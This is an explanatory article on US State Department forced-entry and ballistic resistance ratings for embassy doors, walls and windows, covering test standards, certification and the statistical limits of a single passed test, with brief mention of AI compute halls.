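# Forced-entry resistance ratings for embassy and government buildings, and their use for AI compute halls

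## What is a forced-entry rating, and why do embassies use them?

A forced-entry rating is the minimum time, in minutes, that a door, window, wall panel or other part of a building's shell withstood attack by a specified team with specified tools in a test. The US State Department requires such ratings for parts of its embassies and consulates, usually together with resistance to gunfire. It labels products that meet both requirements FE/BR (forced-entry and ballistic resistant). The Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security runs the program, and Revision H of its test standard, SD-STD-01.01, dates from June 2020. Such ratings may also suit other buildings whose owners fear a determined attack and would have to wait for help. One candidate is the compute hall, the room or building in a data center that holds the servers that train or run AI models.

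### A door rated 15 minutes

A 15-minute rating on a door means that a sample of that door, mounted in its frame with its own hinges and locks, kept the test team from making an opening of a set size for at least 15 minutes. The same door might give way sooner to a bigger team or to tools not included in the test, and it might hold much longer against a few unprepared people. The rating covers only the door, so a rated door adds little protection if the wall around it is weak.

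A rating also applies only to the door as the laboratory tested it. A residential building at the US embassy in Kabul has 14 FE/BR doors, which protect staff, communications equipment, generators and electrical switchgear. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Assistance Report* (2017), an inspector found in December 2015 that the forced-entry locks on two sets of double doors did not engage properly. The Department's construction office reported the fault corrected. In February 2016 the same inspector, in Kabul to look at other buildings, found that someone had ground down the strike plates, the parts of the lock that receive the latch, to make the doors shut. In his view, any such change "effectively decertifies the door". The contractor maintained that the grinding was minor and did not affect security. The original rating can't be used to determine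 who was right, because the laboratory tested a door with intact plates. As of January 2017, nobody had replaced the ground-down plates.

### Delay, detection and response

An element is a rated part of the building's shell, together with its frame and fixings. A layer is a closed boundary of elements around whatever needs protection, including the walls, floor, roof, doors and every other opening. Attackers can choose where to break in, so a layer with a 15-minute door in a five-minute wall resists attack for only about five minutes.

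Delay time is the time an attacker needs to get through an element or a layer. Response time is the time from the alarm until a force able to stop the attacker arrives. Only the delay that remains after detection helps the defenders. If D is the total delay, t is the time the attacker has worked before the alarm, and R is the response time, then D − t must be at least R. The delay that must remain after detection is called the required delay.

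The delay a door provides is useful only after the alarm sounds. Suppose responders are 12 minutes away and the only barrier is a door rated for 15 minutes. If the alarm sounds at the first blow, they arrive with three minutes to spare. If the attackers work unnoticed for five minutes, only ten minutes of delay remain, and the responders arrive two minutes late even though the door held for its full rated time. A crowd storming an embassy is noticed at once, so nearly all of the delay is useful. A quiet break-in at a leased office at night may go unnoticed for longer, leaving less time to respond.

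Embassy designers plan for detection and delay together. The National Research Council's 1986 *Design Criteria for a New Generation of U.S. Embassy Buildings* calls for a site perimeter that slows people who climb over or break through it and has devices to detect them. Entrances need at least as much protection as the barrier on either side. Inside, the criteria place staff behind a layer called the "hardline", which separates secure areas from public ones and resists both forced entry and gunfire.

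### Forced entry, gunfire and blast

The Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), an online reference on building design, treats forced entry, gunfire and explosives as different threats with different remedies. Of the three, only forced entry suits a rating in minutes. Common ballistic rating systems grade products by whether they stop a particular projectile at a particular velocity, and time is hardly a factor. The usual first defense against explosives is distance between the bomb and the building, which engineers call standoff, with a stronger structure where there isn't enough distance.

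A product can do well against one of these threats and badly against another, so a "15 minutes" rating is little guide to bullet resistance and no guide to whether the product would withstand a truck bomb. According to WBDG, the State Department combines standoff against vehicles and people on foot with a façade that limits blast debris and resists forced entry and bullets, and a frame designed to resist progressive collapse, the spread of a local failure through the structure. WBDG describes the Department's threat assumptions and performance criteria as generally much more demanding than those of other government agencies.

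The 1986 committee found that most attacks on US embassy buildings since 1968 had involved bombs or arson, often both, so forced entry was not the most common danger. It judged the public areas outside the hardline the most vulnerable. To limit fire, it proposed dividing buildings into compartments. A forced-entry rating does not measure fire resistance, and people sheltering behind a strong door also need protection from smoke. A rated door does not stop an employee or contractor who is allowed through it.

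### Why an embassy buys time

An embassy depends on the host country's police and soldiers for its outer defense, but does not command them. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives the host state a special duty to protect a mission's premises, but hosts vary in how quickly and willingly they act. US law accounts for this by requiring the threat list that ranks posts by danger to consider host government support.

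A mission's own security forces are small. Section 4802 of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the main statute on the Secretary of State's security duties, mentions local guard services and Marine Corps security guards. Section 4865 of the same title directs the State and Defense Departments to agree on procedures for rapid response, including options for sending additional military personnel to dangerous posts. Those personnel may have to come from another country, and no door will hold long enough for them to arrive on a long flight. In the first hour, a post therefore relies mostly on its guards, its barriers and the host country.

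A barrier that delays attackers gives staff time to move from the public rooms to a safe haven, a protected space where they can wait for help, and to secure or destroy classified material. The 1986 committee wanted two separate protective areas in different parts of each new building. *ADS Chapter 562 Physical Security Programs (Overseas)* (2019), the security rules of USAID, then the US foreign aid agency, required safe areas and safe havens with room for at least half of the agency's staff. Each person was to have at least ten square feet (about 0.9 square meters), which is enough room to stand during a wait of limited length.

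A State Department solicitation (2025) also gives the FE/BR program a modest purpose, which is to "delay unauthorized entry" and reduce the threat from firearms in order to protect personnel and sensitive national security information. It does not suggest that the barriers will keep attackers out indefinitely. If the host government will not send help, or sides with the attackers, the extra minutes may only postpone the outcome.

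### From mobs to truck bombs

The program grew out of attacks by people on foot. In February 1979 guerrillas attacked the US embassy in Tehran, and in November militants seized it and took its staff hostage. Later that month a crowd burned the embassy in Islamabad, and in December another crowd attacked the embassy in Tripoli. According to the 1986 criteria, State's buildings office and its Office of Security had by then been working on the outer shell of embassies for at least five years, starting with measures against mobs and unauthorized entry. The work therefore began by about 1981, before the bombings usually credited with prompting modern embassy security.

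Those bombings came in 1983, when vehicles loaded with explosives struck the US embassy in Beirut and then the Marine barracks there. The State Department asked a panel under Admiral Bobby Inman to review its security, and The Foreign Service Journal (2015) describes steady reinforcement over the 30 years after his report. The panel recommended a seven-year building program that would have required the Department to build or rebuild more embassy facilities than the United States had constructed abroad in its whole history.

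The National Research Council committee wrote its criteria for that program. It wanted the Department to specify the performance it required and let designers choose the methods and materials. A rating in minutes fits that preference well. In a companion chapter, the National Academies' *Improving Security in the Planning, Design, Construction, and Management*, the committee suggested that the Department standardize security windows and doors and buy them in bulk. It warned that a "hardened" building would cost more, and acknowledged that any minimum standard means accepting some risk because none can defeat every threat. The published criteria give only the titles of the two recommendations most relevant here, those on exterior walls and openings.

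Congress passed the Omnibus Diplomatic Security and Antiterrorism Act in August 1986. The Act led to the creation of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security and made it responsible for protecting posts abroad, according to *Diplomatic Security* (2014), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. New construction standards followed in June 1991. After the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, Congress passed the Secure Embassy Construction and Counterterrorism Act of 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Diplomatic Security, Embassy Construction, and the Role of Congress* identifies two main requirements in that Act. All US government staff under the ambassador's authority should work on one site, and a new facility should stand at least 100 feet (about 30 meters) from its property line.

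### What the law requires and what it leaves open

No federal statute on embassy security sets a forced-entry rating. Section 4802 requires the Secretary of State to develop and carry out policies and programs, including standards, for the security of diplomatic operations. These duties include security-related construction and research to develop protective measures, but the section leaves the choice of tests, times and elements to the Department. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security has used that discretion to research products as well as to set rules. Its *SentryGlas FEBR Information Release* (2016) updated a 2009 announcement of a laminated glass design, built around a commercial plastic interlayer, that met the standard's requirements for forced entry and gunfire.

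Section 4865 is more specific, but its numbers concern blast. Since amendments in 2022, a new facility in a sufficiently threatened location no longer has to stand 100 feet back. It may instead match the blast performance of a building at that distance or meet an equivalent engineering standard. The one-site rule still applies in such places, with wider exemptions. The 2025 solicitation cites both sections as the legal basis of the FE/BR program. Section 4802 clearly supports the program, but section 4865 does so only loosely because it does not mention forced entry. Still, the 2022 change may mean that the building's shell has to provide more of the delay, since an intruder has less open ground to cross when a building is nearer the street.

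Congress also left room for judgment about how much protection is enough. One purpose of the law, under section 4801 of the U.S. Code as amended in 2022, is to promote a culture of risk management instead of risk avoidance.

### Where the rules call for rated elements

The State Department's rulebook, the Foreign Affairs Manual, covers embassy buildings in a chapter titled *Physical Security of Facilities Abroad*. The 2006 version holds all embassy offices to standards approved by the Overseas Security Policy Board, a body of US agencies with staff abroad. New buildings must meet these standards in full, and existing ones as far as feasible. The chapter gives no forced-entry times and refers readers to two handbooks, 12 FAH-5 and 12 FAH-6, which the Department does not publish in full.

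Other agencies' documents reveal some of what the handbooks contain. The inspectors' Kabul report mentions standards for doors, windows, wall construction, perimeter walls and fences, and notes that housing within or adjoining an embassy's main office building must meet the same standards as the offices. The USAID rules list the points on which that agency went further than State. 12 FAH-5 called for a five-minute forced-entry standard for doors and window grilles, while USAID required 15 minutes for both, plus ballistic resistance for the doors. The rules also mention FE/BR doors at office buildings, at the guard booths and screening areas at compound entrances, and at the generator rooms of safe havens. At least two grades were therefore in use by 2019, but neither agency's public rules explain how it chose its required time.

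A post generally needs an exception to have a door below the required rating. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's Physical Security Waivers and Exceptions* (2024) distinguishes exceptions, which posts need when they fall short of the Board's standards, from waivers, which they need when they fall short of the statute on co-location or setback. The Assistant Secretary for Diplomatic Security can approve exceptions, whereas a waiver for an embassy's main office building also requires written notice to Congress. Office buildings that the Department designed or acquired before July 1991 generally need no exception, although a leased one loses that status when the Department signs a new lease.

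That exemption covered many buildings. GAO reported in 2014 that about two-thirds of embassy and consulate compounds dated from before June 1991. For newer buildings, the 2024 review found that the Bureau did not consistently make posts request exceptions for substandard facilities, and had no formal controls to ensure that posts took the compensating measures they had promised. The doors of a US mission therefore may not have a particular rating, or any rating.

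## How does the State Department test and certify an element?

To rate an element under SD-STD-01.01, a laboratory mounts a sample in a frame, shoots at it if the maker also wants a ballistic rating, and has a team attack it with a fixed set of tools for 5, 15 or 60 minutes. The sample passes if the team does not make a hole large enough for a solid object of a set size to fit through. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security then decides whether to certify the product.

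### What is public about the standard

The State Department treats SD-STD-01.01 as proprietary, but its *Updated List of Approved Labs* (2026) gives an email address for requesting an electronic copy. Revision H replaced an amended Revision G of 1993, and most public descriptions of the test cover that older version.

*Forced Entry Testing of Five-Minute Walls* (Malone and Watt, 1996), written by engineers who ran the test, describes it most fully. It reports 13 attacks on wall panels, which the US Army's Waterways Experiment Station carried out over two days in 1995 for the Department's buildings office. The attacks followed Revision G, but only at its five-minute level. The main public source for the longer levels is UFGS 08 34 01, a template that the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) prepares and that designers of US military buildings adapt for each project. USACE's *Forced Entry Resistant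 Components* (2009) summarizes the State standard's levels, team sizes and failure criterion. There is little on gunfire beyond Thermosash's *US Department of State SD-STD-01.01* (2022), a one-page summary by a façade maker, which should carry less weight because it is a secondary source.

None of these sets out the whole procedure, but anyone can buy the standard for a closely related test. This is F3038, *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), published by the standards body ASTM International. It lists Revision G among its reference documents and has the same three levels as the State standard, plus a 30-minute level and an option for the buyer to set another time. The Steel Door Institute, a trade body, describes the State test in *Forced Entry Doors* as similar to F3038 but specific to government facilities. F3038 is therefore a good guide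 to how such a test runs, but it doesn't establish what the State standard requires on any one point.

ASTM first issued F3038 in 2014, revised it in 2021 and reapproved it in October 2026. The reapproved edition, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2026), keeps the same scope and threat, "a spontaneous mob using readily available hand tools". Thermosash also says the State test imitates a mob trying to force its way through a barrier. This threat fits the program's origins in the embassy attacks of 1979. The rated minutes therefore measure resistance to a crowd using whatever tools it can find, not to a small group that has studied the building and brought equipment chosen for it.

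### The sample and its mounting

Under F3038 the maker submits a full-size sample, ready to install, with the same materials, finish and anchor bolts as the product it sells. The laboratory mounts the sample according to the maker's installation instructions. If it can't, ASTM does not allow the test. A maker who sells two windows joined side by side has to submit them joined, because the joint may be the weakest part.

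The frame that holds the sample imitates a permanent steel or concrete structure. It must not strengthen or weaken the sample, or give the attackers leverage they would lack at a real building. If installers normally fit a product into a slightly larger opening, the laboratory leaves a gap of about 5 millimeters on every side. The room must be between 15 and 29 °C, so the test does not directly measure how plastic layers in a window would behave in a desert summer or a northern winter.

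Malone and Watt designed steel frames for the State tests to limit how far the wall panels moved and to approximate the way builders anchor such walls in the field. The panels measured 8 by 8 feet (about 2.4 meters square). The frames supported the wood-stud panels along all four edges, but the concrete-block panels only at the top and bottom. The frame affects the results because a panel that can move absorbs blows differently from one that can't.

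Under F3038, the laboratory also checks doors and other moving parts before attacking them. It opens, closes and locks each one five times, then pushes and pulls it near each lock. A door that does not work properly fails the whole test, and nobody may alter the assembly after this check. This prevents a maker from earning a rating with a door that is strong only because it barely opens.

### The gunfire test

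F3038 has no equivalent to the State test's gunfire stage. According to Thermosash, the laboratory fires many rounds in set patterns at both the door and its frame. It uses a test barrel for each shot, presumably because a laboratory barrel gives more consistent results than a service weapon. Thermosash's summary runs the ammunition types together in one phrase, but they are most likely 5.56 mm rifle rounds, shotgun rounds and 7.62 mm NATO rifle rounds. The door and lock manufacturer ASSA ABLOY confirms the two rifle calibers for its own 60-minute door, which it says stops multiple impacts of each.

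Makers of doors rated for both ballistic and forced-entry resistance say that testers shoot the sample first and then try to break through it. This order is harder on the door because bullets have already damaged it when the forced-entry test begins. It is also realistic, since an armed crowd might well shoot at a door before trying to break it down.

Published labels show forced-entry and bullet resistance separately. Thermosash uses "5FE" for five minutes of forced-entry resistance alone and "15FE/BR" for 15 minutes combined with bullet resistance. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security's *SentryGlas Xtra FEBR Information Release* (2020) lists a laminated glass design 2.392 inches (about 61 millimeters) thick that passed for "15-minute FE and Rifle BR". The word "Rifle" matters to a buyer because "BR" alone does not identify the ammunition.

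### Three levels and a disputed team size

According to USACE's specification, the State Department standard has three levels: 5 minutes against two attackers, 15 minutes against six, and 60 minutes against six. Thermosash lists the same numbers. Malone and Watt used two attackers in their five-minute tests, which confirms the lowest level firsthand.

The USACE specification also has a table of equivalent standards that lists two attackers at every level, which contradicts the text a few pages later. The table in an older edition listed six attackers for both 15 and 60 minutes, so the current table is probably wrong, probably because of an editing error. The discrepancy matters because the specification tells designers to use this table when they match a standard to a threat. A designer who relied on it would think a 60-minute door had been tested against two people for an hour, or 120 attacker-minutes,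 when the true figure is 360.

Attacker-minutes are only a rough measure, since six people can't all reach a lock at once. Malone and Watt's two attackers were both right-handed and could not swing at the same spot together, so they took turns. F3038 lets its team alternate to limit fatigue. The larger team may therefore help mainly because someone fresh is always working.

F3038 tests use six people at every level, while State's five-minute test uses two. The two five-minute ratings therefore reflect different team sizes, although their labels look alike.

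Malone and Watt also recorded that both attackers were 19 years old, muscular and in excellent condition, and weighed 240 and 180 pounds (109 and 82 kilograms). They had some experience in construction but none in forced-entry testing. F3038 requires six people, who need only be in good health and capable of the work. The maker can exclude anyone who helped build or install the sample.

### Where the team attacks

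In both tests, someone other than the attackers chooses the target. Under F3038, the test director chooses it, after receiving a full set of plans and looking for the places most likely to fail. ASTM calls each distinct part, such as the glass, frame, hinges or lock, a dissimilar component. The attack starts with one of the parts the director considers weakest, and every such part has to withstand a separate attack for the full time. To earn a 15-minute rating, a door with a lock edge, a hinge edge and a glass panel would face three 15-minute attacks, or 45 minutes in total.

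An element's rating is the shortest time that any of its parts lasted, rounded down to the nearest rating level. If a door's glass lasts an hour, its hinges 40 minutes and its lock 20 minutes, the door is rated at 15 minutes.

Public accounts of the State test describe a similar approach with less detail. Thermosash mentions attacks on hinges, seams and fittings. *Department of State Forced Entry Testing*, by NTS, a commercial laboratory approved by the Department, describes attempts to penetrate an element or distort an edge until a fitting comes loose. In Malone and Watt's tests, the deputy test director told the attackers how each wall was built and assigned each attack to a particular area, including joints that had proved weak in the Department's earlier tests.

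The attackers know more than most rioters would, because they know the construction and an expert has pointed them to a likely weak spot. But unlike a mob, the F3038 team is not allowed to inspect the sample before the test or during breaks, or to discuss progress.

### The tools

Attackers may use only listed tools. Malone and Watt's list for the five-minute level had 14 kinds of hand tool, including hammers, a crowbar, chisels, pliers, a two-person ram and a wooden push broom, but no power tools or torches. The standard limited how many of each the team could have, and the team checked before each test that every tool was there and working.

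Public information about the tools used at the longer levels is limited. According to Thermosash, the six attackers have an "extended range" of tools at 15 minutes and a wider range at 60 minutes, but its summary does not list them. USACE compares the tools in the State standard as a whole with the "low" grade, the second lowest of five on a military severity scale. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile if the 60-minute list is much heavier than the five-minute one. Without the standard's own tool lists, a designer should not assume that a 60-minute rating covers any particular power tool.

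In the State test, the attack team can't retrieve a tool that falls through the hole or sharpen a blunt one. F3038 has the same rule on dropped tools and does not allow the team to replace a tool that the sample has damaged. These rules favor products that wear out tools, which is fair if real attackers have only what they could carry, but a large crowd could probably find replacements.

### The clock

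Malone and Watt mounted a digital clock with eight-inch numerals above the panel, where everyone could see it and the video cameras could record it. The deputy test director announced each minute and counted down the last ten seconds. He stopped the test and noted the time if the attackers got through, and otherwise stopped it at five minutes.

If the State Department's observers agreed, the researchers could then continue the test to find out how much longer the wall would last. They added up to two more five-minute periods, with breaks of 15 to 25 minutes between them, and counted only the time spent attacking. In one test, a sheet of plywood came off the wall and knocked over the clock. The team waited about 20 minutes, and the count resumed where it had stopped.

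F3038 also counts only working time. The team may not rest in tests of 15 minutes or less. In longer tests, it may rest for five minutes after every 15 minutes of continuous work, so a 60-minute test with rests after 15, 30 and 45 minutes would take 75 minutes from start to finish. The clock also stops for photographs and safety inspections, but it keeps running while attackers use their bare hands.

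A 60-minute rating may thus mean more than an hour of real delay against a team that tires and stops. Relying on that extra time is unsafe, because a larger group could keep working by sending in fresh people.

### What counts as a hole

Under the State standard, an element fails once the attackers pass either of two rigid test objects completely through it. One is a box measuring 12 by 12 by 8 inches (about 30 by 30 by 20 centimeters), and the other is a cylinder 12 inches across and 12 inches long. The objects stand in for a person, and Malone and Watt describe the attackers' aim as a "man-passable" opening.

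The box fits through a hole as small as 8 by 12 inches. A round hole 12 inches across would admit the cylinder but not the box, whose smallest face measures 14.4 inches from corner to corner. Using both objects therefore detects both flat, wide holes and round ones. In all of Malone and Watt's tests that ended in penetration, the object that went through was the box.

F3038 uses a single object, an elliptical cylinder of wood board 400 millimeters wide, 225 millimeters deep and 300 millimeters high. The smallest opening that admits it is about 225 by 300 millimeters, or roughly 9 by 12 inches, so attackers must make a hole of nearly the same size in both tests. ASTM adds the condition that one attacker must push the whole object through by hand. A product also fails if the mounting hardware gives way, even if the panel is intact.

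Under both criteria, a smaller hole does not end the test, even if it is big enough for an arm, a hose or a thrown bottle of gasoline. This is a reasonable threshold for an embassy that wants to keep a crowd out, though protection against fire has to come from other measures.

### From a passed test to a certificate

Passing the test and receiving a certificate are separate steps. Malone and Watt reported their times and left it to the Department's buildings office to decide which walls, if any, to certify. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security decides whether to certify commercial products.

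A maker's statement that a door "meets" the standard is weaker evidence than a certificate. ASSA ABLOY says its 60-minute door and frame meet Revision G, based on tests by an independent laboratory. It also says that nobody from the General Services Administration, which manages many federal buildings, witnessed the tests. NTS, by contrast, says State Department staff witness all of its tests under the standard. A buyer who needs an FE/BR door for an embassy should ask for the Bureau's certificate.

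The certificate covers the door, frame and hardware as one assembly, but a door may also need separate approval for its lock. Multi-point locks secure a door to its frame in several places. Under *Department of State Multi-Point Lock Requirements* (2022), the Bureau's lock shop must approve every such lock in an approved FE/BR or blast-resistant door.

In its specification, USACE tells military buyers to accept only duplicates of the items that passed testing, with locks and hinges identical to those on the tested door or equal in performance and number. The door's maker must specify the number, size, material and length of the anchors that hold the frame in the wall. The government's contracting officer must approve the test results before the product reaches the site. A product without test results can therefore delay a project, and USACE warns designers to allow time for testing. When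 USACE wrote the specification, no maker had tested a vehicle door to any of the standards it covers.

A certificate states only a minimum resistance time, so a wall certified for 15 minutes might fail in the sixteenth minute or last an hour. The Bureau evidently wants to know how long the walls in its own buildings would last. According to the State Department's *Forced Entry Concrete Panel Design* (2021), its research section was working to find the "Test To Failure" time of the standard FE/BR walls in embassies.

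### What happens after a design change

Once a product has passed ASTM F3038, the maker can't change the design without a new test, and the result applies only to the size, construction and mounting that the laboratory tested. This rule would support the Kabul inspector's view of the ground-down strike plates, but it governs the designs that makers sell and doesn't directly address damage to an installed door.

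The Bureau of Diplomatic Security's 2016 results covered glass designs with the plastic interlayer SentryGlas. When a clearer version, SentryGlas Xtra, became available, the Bureau did not extend those results to it. The 2020 release lists designs that had themselves passed with the new interlayer. Likewise, Security Today's *Bayer’s Protective Facade Certified for U.S. Department of State Buildings* (2013) reports the certification of two versions of one façade system, not the whole product line.

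Size appears to be an exception under Revision H. The only public account of what that revision changed is a procurement website's summary of the files attached to a December 2024 State Department notice. According to the summary, makers can increase the size of a certified system by up to 80 percent, but there are tighter limits on reducing the size of windows and other transparent systems. The summary does not specify whether the 80 percent applies to area or to each dimension. A one-square-meter window could grow to 1.8 square meters if it applies to area, or to more than three if it applies to each dimension.

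The same summary mentions a simpler certification process, revised procedures for both kinds of test, many more shots in the gunfire test, fuller documentation requirements, and broad discretion for the Department in issuing certificates. The summary looks machine-written, and its account of the laboratory list expands "FE" as "field evaluations" instead of "forced entry", so the standard itself is a more reliable source for the size rule.

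### The laboratories and the change of revision

Makers must use a laboratory that the Bureau has approved. According to the State Department (2024), a laboratory can qualify if it understands the standard, can meet established industry practices and communicates well with the Bureau's research section. It must also be able and willing to run both forced-entry and gunfire tests. F3038 sets a more formal condition, accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories.

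Approval lets a laboratory compete for work but does not guarantee any. The State Department's *DS Approval of the National Institute for Aviation Research* (2015) states this in a letter to the institute, an aviation research center in Wichita, Kansas, that gained approval under Revision G. Makers choose among approved laboratories, so a laboratory has some commercial reason to please them, which makes it more important that State Department witnesses be present.

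The list of laboratories has grown under Revision H. An update in December 2024 replaced the June 2020 version and added two laboratories. The procurement website's summary includes BRE Global in the United Kingdom and Element U.S. Space & Defense in Maryland among those on the list, but doesn't identify the new ones. In April 2026 the State Department added another, Susquehanna Labs. In the 2026 notice, the Department also offers copies of "Revision H, v3", which may mean that it has amended the standard since 2020, or only that the laboratory list inside the standard is in its third version.

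Some other documents continued to cite the 1993 Revision G after Revision H replaced it. USACE updated the references in its specification in April 2026, nearly six years after Revision H appeared, but the specification still cites Revision G. ASTM also cited Revision G in the 2021 edition of F3038. The Bureau's 2020 glass designs passed under Revision G two months before it was replaced. A contract that requires "15 minutes to SD-STD-01.01" without naming a revision could therefore mean either of two tests, one of which apparently involves far fewer shots.

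## How much does a passed test prove?

A laboratory test shows how long one sample lasted, but buyers also want to know how long the door or window in their own building would hold. That depends on how much results vary, how well the factory and installer did their work, and how the product has aged. The fullest public evidence comes from the State Department's tests of cheap walls in 1995 and its work since 2009 on a new kind of security glass.

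### The five-minute walls

Malone and Watt tested walls that the Department's buildings office had designed to withstand attack for five minutes, taking into account cost and the materials available at posts abroad. They started with four panels, two framed with wood studs and two made of hollow concrete blocks 4 inches (about 10 centimeters) thick. Wood and gypsum board covered both faces of each panel. After attacking each block panel once, they replaced its front covering with one that had one less layer of wood, then attacked it again in a different place. They counted the modified walls as two more panels, for a total of six, and carried out 13 attacks in all.

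| Panel | Wood on the attacked side | Time to penetration (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood studs 8 inches apart | One layer of boards | 2:45, 3:11, 3:35, 4:56 |
| Wood studs 16 inches apart | One layer of plywood | 2:50, 4:50, 5:12, 5:49, more than 5:00 |
| Concrete block | Two layers of plywood | 14:31 |
| Concrete block | Two layers of boards | More than 5:00 |
| Concrete block, modified | One layer of plywood | 4:48 |
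| Concrete block, modified | One layer of boards | 3:01 |

The team got through within five minutes in eight of the 13 attacks. The first wood panel failed in all four attacks, the second failed in two of five, and both modified block panels failed. Malone and Watt concluded that only the two original block panels had shown "with a high degree of certainty" that they could last five minutes. They called the wood panels largely unsatisfactory but thought extra layers or bigger studs might bring a wood wall up to the standard.

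Four of the 13 times fell within 12 seconds of the five-minute mark, so small differences in the attack could have changed the outcome. The researchers treated the 5:12 result as inconclusive. The attackers had lost both sledgehammers through the hole, and with them would probably have finished in under five minutes.

After the first test, the two men on the attack team changed how they took turns, and Malone and Watt judged the new method much more efficient. In a later test, a technician replaced the heavier man. These changes weaken the report's conclusion that one type of metal connector held the studs in place better than three others. The only direct attacks on that connector came in the first test, before the men changed their method, and in the test with the substitute. It may still be the best of the four, and it had the highest manufacturer's load rating, but the attack times alone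 don't establish that it is the best.

The block panels also show how much a hidden detail can matter. With two layers of plywood on the attacked side, the panel lasted 14:31, and with one layer it lasted 4:48. The comparison is imperfect because the second attack was on the same panel as the first. Still, a builder who left out one sheet of plywood could turn a wall that passes easily into one that fails, and nobody could see the difference once the gypsum board was up.

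### The glass that needed a thicker middle

Security windows at embassies have typically used glass-clad polycarbonate, in which layers of glass cover a tough plastic. The layers tend to separate with age (delamination). In October 2009 the Bureau of Diplomatic Security announced an alternative that had passed its tests for forced entry and gunfire. The new design had two panes with an air gap between them. Each pane had two glass sheets with an interlayer of SentryGlas, a stiff plastic then made by DuPont.

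In a press release the next spring, DuPont (2010) announced that the Bureau had certified "SentryGlas interlayers" for more than 400 diplomatic facilities. This overstated the result, because the Bureau had identified one arrangement of glass and plastic that worked in a typical frame. The result applied to that whole arrangement, not to the interlayer alone.

By October 2016 the Bureau had doubled the recommended interlayer thickness in the inner pane from 0.09 to 0.18 inch (2.3 to 4.6 millimeters), based on forced-entry tests since 2009. It also disclosed that some SentryGlas systems had failed the forced-entry test. In most of those cases, a major cause was that the glass manufacturer had laminated the layers incorrectly, leaving little or no adhesion between plastic and glass.

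The 2016 notice gives no count of passes and failures, so it is hard to know how much of the trouble came from bad workmanship and how much from a design with too little margin. The Bureau probably thought both mattered, since a thicker interlayer would not obviously fix poor adhesion. The notice also gives no advice for owners of windows built to the 2009 design.

The Bureau recommended two checks on the bond. In the "pummel" test, someone hits a sample of laminated glass with a hammer and examines how well the plastic still sticks to the glass. The compressive shear test measures the bond's strength as a number. Both are much cheaper than a six-person attack on a finished window, and a factory can repeat them on every batch.

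A newer interlayer, SentryGlas Xtra, eliminated some possible lamination mistakes. Sparrowgrove's *Notice to Manufacturers* (2020), the memo accompanying the Bureau's results for the material, reported that it adheres better. Makers no longer need to use an adhesion promoter or track which side of the glass touched molten tin during manufacture. All three designs in the memo have 0.2 inch of interlayer in the inner pane, in one sheet or two, so the Bureau did not return to the thinner version.

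The memo went to nine manufacturers and let them adopt the designs after a technical review, without repeating the tests. This saves money and spreads a good design quickly, but it also means a window may be certified without anyone having attacked a sample from the factory that made it. Given what the Bureau learned about lamination by 2016, a buyer of such a window has good reason to ask for the factory's bond tests.

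### "Not an empirical test"

In the 2016 notice, the Bureau of Diplomatic Security wrote that its test uses a six-man team and readily available hand tools, and that "as such it is not an empirical test". The test is empirical in the ordinary sense, since people attack a window and someone records what happens, so the Bureau most likely meant that it is not a controlled measurement. Six people with hammers tire, improve, lose tools and have good and bad days, whereas a machine that tests steel pulls every bar in the same way.

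ASTM gives a similar caution in its *Standard Test Method for Security Glazing Materials And Systems* (2021), a related standard for glass. It describes the method as "based on field experience rather than laboratory analysis" and intends it for comparing products, not for proving that a product will always keep attackers out.

A committee at BSI, the British standards institution, raised the same worry about four European standards on burglar resistance. It voted against them, partly because of a lack of repeatability and reproducibility, but BSI had to publish them anyway (BSI, 2021). A test is repeatable if the same laboratory gets the same result again, and reproducible if a different laboratory does. The Bureau has not published figures on either for its own test, and the laboratory-approval criteria that the State Department listed in 2024 do not require a laboratory to match another's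 results on identical samples.

A machine could make the blows more uniform. ASTM F3561, a 2025 test for doors and windows that an active shooter has weakened with gunfire, uses a mechanical impact in place of a person breaking in. But a human team can notice a loose edge and attack it, finding weaknesses that a fixed series of blows might miss. For a barrier meant to stop people, that seems worth some loss of precision, which would matter less if laboratories tested more samples.

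### What one pass shows

Suppose that a fraction p of all the windows made to a design would pass the test. If a laboratory tests n of them, and the results are independent, the chance that all n pass is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. The usual 95 percent lower bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a single specimen passes, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident only that at least 5 percent of the windows would pass. That lower bound rises to 37 percent if three out of three specimens pass, and to 74 percent if ten out of ten do. To show with the same confidence that at least 95 percent of the windows would pass, the laboratory needs about 59 passes in a row, or 93 tests in total if one specimen fails.

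The 5 percent figure is a lower bound on the pass rate, not an estimate of it. A design that has passed once may be excellent, but one pass can't rule out a very poor design, because even a design with a 5 percent pass rate would pass a single test one time in 20.

Attacking the same door several times adds little evidence if each attack targets a different part, because the lock, hinges and glass have then each passed only once. Testing 59 doors under ASTM F3038, with three 15-minute attacks on each, would take about 44 hours of attacks and destroy all 59. A maker of a specialized product that sells in small numbers is unlikely to pay for that.

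The calculation treats the specimens as independent draws from everything the maker will ever sell. In practice, they may come from one batch, and the maker has every reason to build them carefully. Three passes from one good batch are weak evidence about a badly laminated batch made the following year, so the product can be less reliable than the formula suggests.

The formula also leaves out engineering knowledge, which usually justifies more confidence than the formula gives. Engineers know how steel of a given thickness behaves, and a new door may differ only slightly from others that have passed. Malone and Watt had results from only one attack on each of their original block panels, so pass counts alone would not justify their "high degree of certainty". But they could also explain the result. The wood cushioned the blows, and the coverings held the blocks in place even after they broke,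 so the rubble still resisted the attack.

The plywood-covered block wall also passed with a margin, lasting almost three times as long as it needed to. On the first wood panel, the slowest attack took 1.8 times as long as the fastest. If the block wall varied as much, and its one test happened to be at the slow end, a fast attack would still have taken about eight minutes. This estimate is rough because the two walls are built differently, but it is more informative than the pass alone. There is less evidence for the block panel with boards, because the researchers stopped its test at five minutes, when the team had made only a small opening in the front covering.

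### A threshold is not an average

A rating means that the tested sample lasted at least the rated time. Security planners often mistake it for the average delay they should expect, or for a guarantee that every copy of the door will last that long.

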